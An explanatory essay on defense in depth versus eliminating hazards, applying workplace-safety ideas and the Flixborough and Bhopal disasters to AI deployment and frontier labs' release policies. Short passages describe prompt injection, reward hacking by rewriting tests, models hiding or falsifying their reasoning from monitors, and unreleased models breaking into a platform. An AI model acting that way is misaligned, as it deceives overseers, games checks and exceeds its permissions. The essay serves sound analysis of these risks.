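# Layered safeguards versus removing the hazard in AI deployment

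## Hazards, safeguards and the order in which engineers apply them

Defense in depth means protecting against a danger with several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers use it to design reactors, hospitals use it to plan surgery, and AI companies now apply it to systems that act on computers with little supervision. In workplace safety, another rule comes first, which is to remove the danger if possible and guard against it only if not. The two rules are usually compatible, but they conflict when a developer releases a system it knows is dangerous with safeguards around it, and critics answer that the developer should have removed the danger instead.

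### Hazard, risk and safeguard

In *Hazard and Risk*, Ireland's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA), uses the example of water on a floor to distinguish hazard from risk, two words that people often confuse. The water is a hazard because anyone who walks through the room may slip. If the owner puts a barrier across the doorway, hardly anyone will slip, so the risk is lower, but the hazard remains because the water is still there. If the owner mops the floor, the hazard is gone and the barrier is no longer needed.

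A hazard is a property of a system or its situation that can cause harm, whether or not anything guards against it. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. AI safety has borrowed both terms from engineering almost unchanged. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A safeguard, or layer, is anything people add to stop, detect or limit harm from a hazard that is still present. The barrier is therefore a safeguard, but the mop is not, because it removes the hazard.

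After an accident, investigators look for root causes, which are conditions without which the accident would not have happened and whose removal would prevent a repeat. One accident can have several. Suppose a visitor slips because a pipe leaked and a cleaner had moved the barrier. Repairing the pipe or bolting the barrier to the wall would each prevent a repeat, but only the repair removes the hazard. Finding a root cause therefore does not settle whether to remove a hazard or guard against it.

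### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls formalizes the preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sets out five kinds of measure, as ranked by the CDC's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Employers should work from the top of the ranking down.

Elimination removes the hazard at its source. If a factory stops using a toxic chemical, for example, nobody there can come into contact with it. HSA gives the example of leaded petrol. Once the lead was removed, attendants at Irish filling stations no longer risked chronic lead poisoning from petrol, regardless of how carefully they worked.

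Substitution replaces a hazard with a smaller one. For instance, a printing firm can replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones. The replacement needs checking because it may bring its own hazards. For example, laboratories now often use toluene instead of benzene. Toluene is less toxic and is not considered a carcinogen, but HSA warns that it can cause severe neurological harm.

Engineering controls leave the hazard in place and put something physical between it and people, such as a guard over moving machine parts, a fume cupboard or a ventilation system. According to the CDC, the best ones are part of the equipment's original design, resist tampering and need very little action from users. They still need maintenance, because guards can break and fans can clog.

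Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area. They give no protection when a tired worker skips a step or a short-staffed manager waives it.

Personal protective equipment comes last. A respirator protects only the person wearing it, and only if it fits and someone replaces it when it wears out. Single-use dust masks are less effective. HSA notes that they cannot reliably keep a seal against the face and offer little protection against small particles.

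Safeguards lower on the list depend on more people acting correctly more often. Eliminating a hazard takes one decision, which holds unless somebody brings the hazard back. A machine guard also needs regular maintenance, and a procedure needs everyone to follow it on every shift. CDC places the main division below engineering controls because these and the measures above them work "without significant human interaction", while procedures and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

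Elimination and substitution, which come first in the order, may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is being designed, but they can be the hardest to introduce once it is running. If an organization waits until then to consider them, safeguards will be the easier choice. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz developed a set of methods for removing hazards at the design stage, known as inherent safety.

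Employers can still use the lower levels of the hierarchy. CDC tells them to provide protective equipment while they are developing better controls, or where other controls cannot reduce exposure enough. HSA accepts that elimination is not always achievable, but an employer who wants to stop reducing the remaining risk must be able to show that the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

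### Layers with holes

Where a hazard has to stay, engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A nuclear power station cannot run without its core, so designers add cooling equipment, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and heavy confinement. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the best-known picture of layered protection to this industry. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and the psychologist James Reason added holes to them.

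*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the Swiss cheese model, in which each defense against a hazard is like a slice of Swiss cheese. A defense may be an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a written procedure or an alert anesthetist. The holes are its weaknesses, and unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage because another slice covers it. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through them all.

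Precautions against surgery on the wrong part of the body are an example of layered safeguards. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model* lists several: conventions for telling left from right on radiology tests, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a further check of the records and the mark in the operating room. The operation goes ahead on the wrong side only if every safeguard fails, which is far less likely than any one failing, provided the failures are independent. Because a hospital cannot give up surgery, it has little choice but to rely on such checks.

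Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, as when operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a flaw that results from earlier decisions by designers or managers, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, and it can lie dormant for years. Larouzee and Le Coze, in their account of Reason's thinking, write that an accident needs a combination of factors, each necessary and none sufficient. This is why investigators looking for a single root cause often find more than one.

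For the argument over AI, it matters that the drawing puts the hazard outside the cheese, at the start of the arrow, and everything that anyone can improve in the slices. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, most of them in health-care quality work, who said that they knew the model well. Asked how to make care safer in the model's terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. The other options were removing a slice, adding a hole and making all the slices thinner, so nobody could choose removing the hazard. The survey tested how people read a diagram, so it is not evidence that they neglect removing hazards at work. Reason did urge managers to "drain the swamps" in which errors breed, but by swamps he meant latent conditions, which are weaknesses in the organization around the hazard.

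AI safety has adopted both defense in depth and the Swiss cheese diagram used to illustrate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues describes defense in depth as multiple layers "so that if one safeguard fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The report includes a Swiss cheese diagram, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* on the security news site Help Net Security. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release.

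### What "the hazard" means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. If a chatbot writes a destructive command, a person still has to decide whether to run it, but an agent can run it without asking.

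In a prompt injection, an AI agent treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent only to summarize an email in which an attacker has hidden a line telling it to forward confidential contracts, and the agent forwards them.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken.

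A software company might use an AI agent for maintenance. The agent reads bug reports from customers, edits code, runs commands on the company's servers and holds a password to the live customer database. It might delete or leak the customers' records. The hazard could be the agent's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) or its exposure (what its access and permissions let it reach). This sense of "exposure" differs from that of workplace regulators, who use the word for contact between a person and a hazard.

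| Reading | The hazard in the maintenance agent | What counts as removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model knows how to break through security controls | Using a model that lacks the skill |
| Propensity | The model tends to obey commands in bug reports and to force its way past obstacles | Training that ends the tendency |
| Exposure | The password opens the live database | Withdrawing the password and supplying a test database with invented records |

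Engineers can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether withdrawing its password removes the hazard. An engineer who locates the hazard in exposure will say it does, provided that the agent has no other route to the records. A colleague who locates it in capability will see the withdrawal as a safeguard that the agent might learn to bypass. Training against bad tendencies divides people in the same way. It counts as removing the hazard if the tendency is the hazard. Otherwise it resembles staff training, which ranks low on the hierarchy of controls because the good behavior has to hold every time.

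Published work differs on whether a model's behavior can itself be a hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) ties certain hazards to dangerous capabilities and uses propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. Under that scheme, improving a model's propensities lowers the risk but doesn't change the hazard. The worked example in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists a language model generating text with a harmful bias against some groups as a hazard, so changing the model's behavior would change the hazard itself.

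Researchers can at least measure an agent's choices separately from its skill. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a dangerous capability as one way to finish a task, then sends it messages pressuring it to finish. Because the test supplies the capability, the result reflects what the agent chooses rather than how skilled it is.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on factors outside the AI system: where an organization deploys it, what resources it can use and what it has authority to do. It advises limiting each of these to the minimum that the task requires. It sets aside capabilities and propensities, which it calls "intrinsic" factors, because current understanding of how they contribute to a loss of control is too limited. This is a practical choice that leaves open where the danger ultimately lies.

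The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, republished by the Future of Life Institute, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, exposure) as separate sources of risk. It puts skill in using tools under capabilities and access to tools under affordances, so a single function of an agent can fall into both categories. The terms are also unsettled. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, classifies executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, and the model itself as an affordance.

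Engineers had to decide what counts as the hazard long before AI agents existed. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considered a store of flammable liquid. HSE preferred to assess the storage because that description leads most directly to practical measures, although one can argue that the "true hazard" is the liquid's intrinsic properties. The first measure is elimination, which means keeping none of the liquid, followed by keeping less, keeping something safer, or storing it better.

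The same reasoning favors exposure as the working description for many agents, because the company that deploys an agent can quickly withdraw a password but cannot retrain the model. It does not favor exposure in every case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a model without tools has fewer direct means of action but may still have substantial influence if people or other software act on its output. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more resources and permissions. If a model can do that, its capability is part of the hazard along with its access.

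Choosing a reading also doesn't settle the harder question of when safeguards may substitute for removing the hazard. An agent with no skill, initiative or access would be safe but would do no work. If the maintenance agent's job is to repair the live database, it needs access to it, so the company must either keep some of the hazard or give up the job.

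## The argument that safeguards become permission to deploy

When a company keeps a hazard because the work depends on it, safeguards lower the chance of an accident, but managers also rely on them when deciding whether to release the system, how widely and how soon. Critics of defense in depth in AI argue that safeguards can do more harm by making managers more willing to release a system than they prevent by stopping accidents.

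### The premises

The permission argument is the claim that companies use credited safeguards to justify deploying a system whose hazard they could have removed or avoided. "Credit" is a term from safety assessment for the amount of risk reduction that an assessor attributes to a safeguard. Critics usually make only part of the argument. In full, it has five premises:

1. The hazard remains. The developer has put safeguards around it but has not removed it.
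2. Assessors credit the safeguards with bringing the risk below the company's threshold for release.
3. The credit is too generous, so the real risk is higher than the assessed risk.
4. Permission widens use. Once the company approves the system, more people use it, for more tasks and with more access.
5. The pressure to fix the hazard falls, because the product is already on sale and the assessment is finished.

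The conclusion is that more harm follows than if the company had removed the hazard or held the system back.

Researchers can test a system and its safeguards to find out whether the hazard remains and whether the safeguards get too much credit. For example, testers can attack a filter and count how often it fails. The other premises are about institutions, so researchers have to study companies as well as models to learn whether managers treat a passed assessment as approval, whether approval widens use, and whether engineers then stop working on the hazard. Research on risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they are or feel better protected, is also relevant to the claim about wider use.

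Total harm can increase even when safeguards work, if assessors overestimate them and use expands. Suppose that the maintenance agent, without safeguards, would delete customer records in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and that the company tries it on 1,000 tasks a month. The company should expect one deletion a month. Assessors then estimate that new safeguards stop 99% of deletions, and the company raises the workload to 100,000 tasks a month. If the estimate is right, the company should still expect one deletion a month (100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100). If the safeguards stop only 90%, it should expect ten, even though each task is ten times safer than before. Expected harm rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the safeguards reduce the risk of each use.

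The company in this example also gets a hundred times as much work done, and it might accept ten deletions a month in exchange. The problem, according to the permission argument, is that the company expected only one a month when it made its decision.

The argument also assumes that the company had a safer choice. It could always have kept the system off the market, but it would have lost the benefits. Removing the hazard while still selling a useful product is harder, and whether developers can do it depends on the hazard.

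### What the companies' release rules require

The largest AI companies' own policies make release depend on safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability for severe risks, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The executives who decide whether the safeguards are good enough therefore also run the business that sells the model. This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

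Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter than its current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare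 for.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. A company can therefore justify deployment by pointing to its rivals' conduct as well as its own safeguards, a possibility that the permission argument leaves out.

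Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases.

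Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the same pattern. Under the February 2025 version, the company could put a model that had reached a "critical capability level" on general release only after a governance body judged the safety case adequate. A September revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Unlike the hierarchy of controls and some safety laws, none of these policies requires a developer to try removing a hazard before guarding against it. They treat removal as one of several acceptable measures. For AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, Anthropic recommends "some combination" of restricting what the system can reach, monitoring it, showing that it lacks the ability to do irreversible damage, and showing that it lacks the propensity to deceive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry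 body, likewise lists capability limits alongside alignment, detection and access control in its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

In a statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), OpenAI wrote that developers "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards", such as restricting a model's knowledge. This is a good reason to combine removal with other safeguards, but it doesn't justify skipping removal.

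A plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps in its log of policy updates shows how a hazard can stay in place behind layers. The plan, from October 2024, concerned misuse of models for chemical, biological and other weapons. It had four layers:

- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are models that screen prompts and answers as they pass
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
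- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions

All four safeguards limit what users can send and receive, and none removes the knowledge from the model. They leave the hazard in place if the hazard is the model's capability, but if it is exposure, the access controls remove it for everyone they block.

### The critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to leaving the hazard in place. Russell distinguishes making AI safe, which means building a powerful system and then trying to restrain it, from making safe AI, which means choosing a design that is safe from the start. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because it could learn about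 their wishes from their objections. In the terms used for the maintenance agent, Russell wants to remove a dangerous propensity by design. Developers could aim for such a machine, but the proposal does not establish that they can build one with the abilities that customers now pay for.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, is more concerned with who sets the threshold and how. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West contrast AI with nuclear power, where engineers assess systems against levels of risk that society has come to accept. No comparable agreement exists for AI, and they argue that companies have substituted their own looser thresholds and poorly defined terms, a practice the paper calls "safety revisionism". The paper mainly addresses military AI, but its criticism applies to any company that decides for itself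 when a risk is "sufficiently minimized". Khlaaf also argues, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, that assessors need to define the conditions in which a system will operate before they can judge its safety. This is hard for a general-purpose model because people use it for almost anything, so any credit given to its safeguards is poorly supported.

In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), Oscar Delaney suggests that aligning superhuman AI with its developers' intentions may look so hard that most safety researchers do not really try, and "instead build lots of smaller, less consequential defensive layers". Unlike a company that relaxes after a release, these researchers would still be working hard, but on easier problems. Delaney presents this as a possible psychological failure and offers no evidence that it has happened.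 He also lists reasons in favor of layers, including that they use many different skills, and does not ask anyone to change what they work on.

One commenter replied that, for safety engineers, having several barriers does not justify weakening any of them. Delaney answered that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer is not available for another. Both points can be true, because an organization with too few researchers may neglect the main problem even though the engineering principle does not justify doing so.

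In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company, which Nolan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers' charge that Anthropic keeps building a hazard it has itself described supports part of the permission argument, but the organizers' objection to dropping the commitments implies that a rule tying progress to safeguards was worth having.

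### The release debate of November 2026

That same month, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

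The report gives two reasons to think existing safeguards deserve less credit than before. First, reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at reward hacking and may bypass safety restrictions to raise their scores. Second, developers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, a company could not assume that such monitoring deserves as much credit for the next model as it did for the last.

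Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face supports this, since it was carried out by unreleased models, which a rule that applied only at release would not have covered. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Mills's account is good evidence of what insiders believe, but outsiders cannot test the models to see whether those beliefs are right.

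Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), took a more confident view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that developers can never reduce the risks of AI to zero, but can make them "very small" with the right choices. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", in a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had found that its classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

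In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed the first stage of building its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its learned values) from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

The release pause will end when the filters improve, but the models behind them will still contain the same knowledge of how to cause harm. The training delay addresses the hazard more directly, because better alignment would change what the next model tends to do.

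Observers disagree about how much the delay is worth. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters think the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement. Both views may be right, because Amodei was measuring what Anthropic gives up commercially, while the forecasters were measuring how much time everyone else gains.

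The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts part of Amodei's case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing toward superintelligence.

### How the same rule can restrain and license

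A release rule that lets a company deploy a model with adequate safeguards also forbids deploying it without them, and the permission argument describes only the first effect. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows both. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, OpenAI said in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused work and slowed the model down.

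On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly with stronger safeguards, and that only a limited group of testers would have access to its full capabilities. OpenAI had become more certain of the hazard between August and September, so its case for release depended on the protections around the model.

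Read literally, a promise not to deploy a model until the risk is low enough states only a necessary condition. A company that meets it need not deploy, and managers could still ask whether a less dangerous model would do the job. The permission argument applies when managers treat the condition as sufficient, so that passing the assessment ends the discussion. A policy's wording does not show whether managers do this or what the company would have done without the policy. If the company would have released the model anyway, the policy reduced the risk by forcing it to add safeguards, but if it would have held back, the policy made release easier to justify.

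According to Johnson, Amodei thinks blocking new models until safeguards catch up would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. He is more enthusiastic about this than about limits on computing power for AI research, though he is open to those too. Some evidence fits his view that such rules would increase the pressure to fix hazards. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, so the company has a financial reason to want models that need less monitoring.

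However, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to satisfy its assessors as cheaply as they will allow. If assessors give as much credit for a better filter as for a safer model, much of the new effort will probably go into filters. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research. A cap would slow the growth of the hazard without anyone having to judge how good the safeguards are, whereas decisions to block particular models will involve contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

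A voluntary rule also restrains a company only until the company decides to change or drop it. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment before the situation it feared had arisen, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework the same month it slowed Astra down. Neither fact proves that a company changed a rule to escape it, and a rewrite can make a rule stricter.

Requiring developers to remove the hazard first would not prevent overly generous assessments, because someone would still have to certify that the hazard was gone. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A laboratory that has stopped using benzene can check its shelves, but an AI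 developer has only test results to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If the tests missed the skill, the company may release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs.

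## The case for removing the hazard first

Chemical engineers developed the case for removing hazards largely in response to two disasters, an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974 and a gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Both plants held large stocks of dangerous material, and engineers later argued that both could have operated with far less.

### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough processed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. In March 1974 staff found a leaking crack in the fifth. They removed that reactor, connected the ones on either side with a temporary pipe and resumed production. On Saturday 1 June the pipe assembly ruptured, and the escaping vapor formed a cloud that ignited and exploded. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* records 28 workers dead and 36 injured, and notes that there would have been more casualties on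 a weekday, when people would have been in the main office block. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, 18 of the dead were in the control room, and the blast significantly damaged 1,821 homes.

The temporary pipe was an obvious root cause. Trevor Kletz, then safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much cyclohexane to escape. Much of the cyclohexane passed through the reactors unchanged and had to be sent through again, so the plant needed a large stock. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the best way to make the plant safer would have been to convert more of the cyclohexane on each pass and keep less of it.

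Kletz extended the argument to the whole industry in a 1977 lecture, published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether something less hazardous would do, and whether they had to run at high temperatures and pressures. Designers had rarely considered the size of the stock. Kletz wrote that "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design" (reprinted in American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). He did not propose banning large stocks. He wrote that alternatives would take time and might prove impossible, and that good design and operation could keep essential stocks under control.

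ICI's fatal accident rate fell while Kletz advised the company. According to Flavell-While, it was 7 deaths per 100 million working hours in 1968, 4 of them from process accidents, and 2.5 in 1982, with almost none from process accidents. Inherent safety can explain only part of this drop, because Kletz gave the lecture nine years into the period and ICI was also introducing systematic hazard reviews and circulating a newsletter about past accidents.

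### Four ways to shrink a hazard

AIChE groups the methods of inherent safety under four verbs: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimizing means keeping less of a dangerous material, or using smaller equipment where temperatures or pressures are high. A more efficient reaction at Flixborough would have done this. Minimizing can also save money, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment.

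Substitution means replacing a material or process with a less hazardous one. A pesticide plant at Institute, West Virginia, had to chill its tanks of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that is highly toxic when inhaled. The usual coolants contain water, which reacts with MIC. The plant instead used a solvent that does not react with MIC, which made a leak in the chiller less dangerous, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

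Moderating means keeping the material but in a safer form or under milder conditions, for example by diluting or refrigerating it. Another AIChE article gives dynamite as an early example. In 1867 Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert material.

Simplifying means removing complexity that gives a plant more ways to fail. At Institute, the pumps for liquid MIC had no shaft seals, which removed one place where it could leak.

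Engineers class other measures by how much has to work when something goes wrong. Passive measures, such as a double-walled tank, work without any device having to operate. Active measures, such as alarms, sprinklers and automatic valves, must function at the right moment. Procedural measures depend on people. AIChE treats these classes as regions of a spectrum and holds that the label of a borderline case matters little if the design is sound. For example, a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could count as inherent or passive.

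The label matters more for refrigeration, which counts as a way to moderate a hazard but works only while somebody keeps the refrigerator running.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide, the American company that then owned the Institute plant, opened an MIC unit at Bhopal in 1980 to help meet international demand. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank there that held about 40 tonnes of MIC. The reaction heated the tank until most of its contents escaped as gas and drifted over the sleeping city. The plant had several safeguards against such a release:

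- A refrigeration unit could have kept the MIC cold enough to slow the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A spare tank should have been empty so that operators could move MIC into it. It already contained some, and they did not use it.
- A scrubber could neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby.
- A flare tower could burn gas off. Workers had taken out a corroded length of the pipe leading to it and had not yet replaced it.
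- Water sprays could knock gas out of the air, but the jets did not reach the top of the stack from which it was escaping.

Repairs alone would probably not have prevented the disaster, because neither the scrubber nor the flare was designed for so large a release.

Accounts of the death toll vary widely. Flavell-While gives 2,000, while the National Research Council puts immediate deaths at over 3,000. Estimates that include people who died of their injuries in later years reach 15,000 or more.

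MIC was an intermediate at Bhopal, which the plant made in one step and turned into pesticide in another. Storing it allowed one step to continue when the other stopped. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, Kletz considered this storage convenient but not essential. If the plant had used MIC as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of "a hundred tons from a tank". The tank held less than half that amount, but still far more than a few kilograms.

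Suppose a 40-tonne tank and a pipe containing 10 kilograms leak equally often and lose all their contents each time. The tank holds 4,000 times as much, so its safeguards would have to stop 3,999 of every 4,000 leaks to bring its average release down to that of the unguarded pipe. The one leak that got through would still release 40 tonnes over a city.

### The plant at Institute

Within a year of Bhopal, according to Chemical Processing, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates. DuPont, which had been buying MIC from the Institute plant, developed a process that made the chemical and consumed it almost immediately. The Institute plant kept storing MIC for about another 25 years.

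The plant's owners mostly added safeguards. Union Carbide closed the MIC unit for several months after Bhopal and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment. The next owner, Rhône-Poulenc, spent $50 million in the early 1990s on changes, including duplicate leak detectors and an improved scrubber and flare. It also cut the plant's capacity to make MIC by more than 80%, largely because DuPont and other customers no longer needed the chemical. Even so, by 2008 the plant kept up to 200,000 pounds of MIC (about 90 tonnes), roughly twice what the Bhopal tank had held. The National Research Council describes this as about ten days' supply at normal production rates, which let the plant avoid repeatedly starting and stopping its MIC unit.

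On 28 August 2008 a vessel in another part of the plant exploded during a hurried restart and killed two workers. Bayer CropScience, which by then owned the site, had just replaced the control system for methomyl, another pesticide. A safety interlock should have kept methomyl out of the vessel until it held enough hot solvent, but operators had bypassed it. Laboratory samples contained up to eight times the permitted concentration of methomyl, but staff had no time to read the results. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours. The air monitors for MIC leaks had been out of order since May, which made it harder for Bayer to tell emergency services what was happening.

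Debris from the explosion hit a shield around an above-ground tank that normally held about 37,000 pounds (17 tonnes) of MIC. No MIC escaped, but the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that debris on a different path could have broken a vent pipe on the tank and released the gas. The shield supports the case for layers, because it was in place when the interlock and the monitors were not working, and nobody had to switch it on. But without the tank beside the methomyl unit, there would have been no risk of the explosion causing a second Bhopal.

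Bayer announced in 2009 that it would cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80% and do without the above-ground tank. It still made 9 million pounds of MIC that year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned one of the pesticides that Bayer made from MIC, and Bayer agreed to give up another. Bayer planned to restart MIC production in early 2011, after changes to the plant, but local residents sued in February and a court halted the restart. Bayer abandoned MIC the following month because it could no longer be ready for that year's growing season. Regulation, commercial decisions and a lawsuit therefore removed the hazard, rather than engineers finding a safer way to make the same products.

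#### The 2012 study of alternatives

At Congress's request, the Chemical Safety Board commissioned the National Research Council to study whether the plant could have worked differently. The council's committee compared four options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | Less wastewater than other methods | A large stock of MIC near homes and a university |
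| Make the pesticide without MIC | No worker can be exposed to MIC | Possibly a less pure product, with more hazardous dust |
| Make MIC and use it at once | No catastrophic release into the community | A major redesign and a less pure product |
| Rearrange the equipment | Less MIC in storage and safer transfers within the site | Some MIC still in storage |

No option was best on every measure of cost and benefit. The committee considered only alternatives that the plant's owners had already examined, because a full analysis of even one process typically costs millions of dollars, so a better option may exist.

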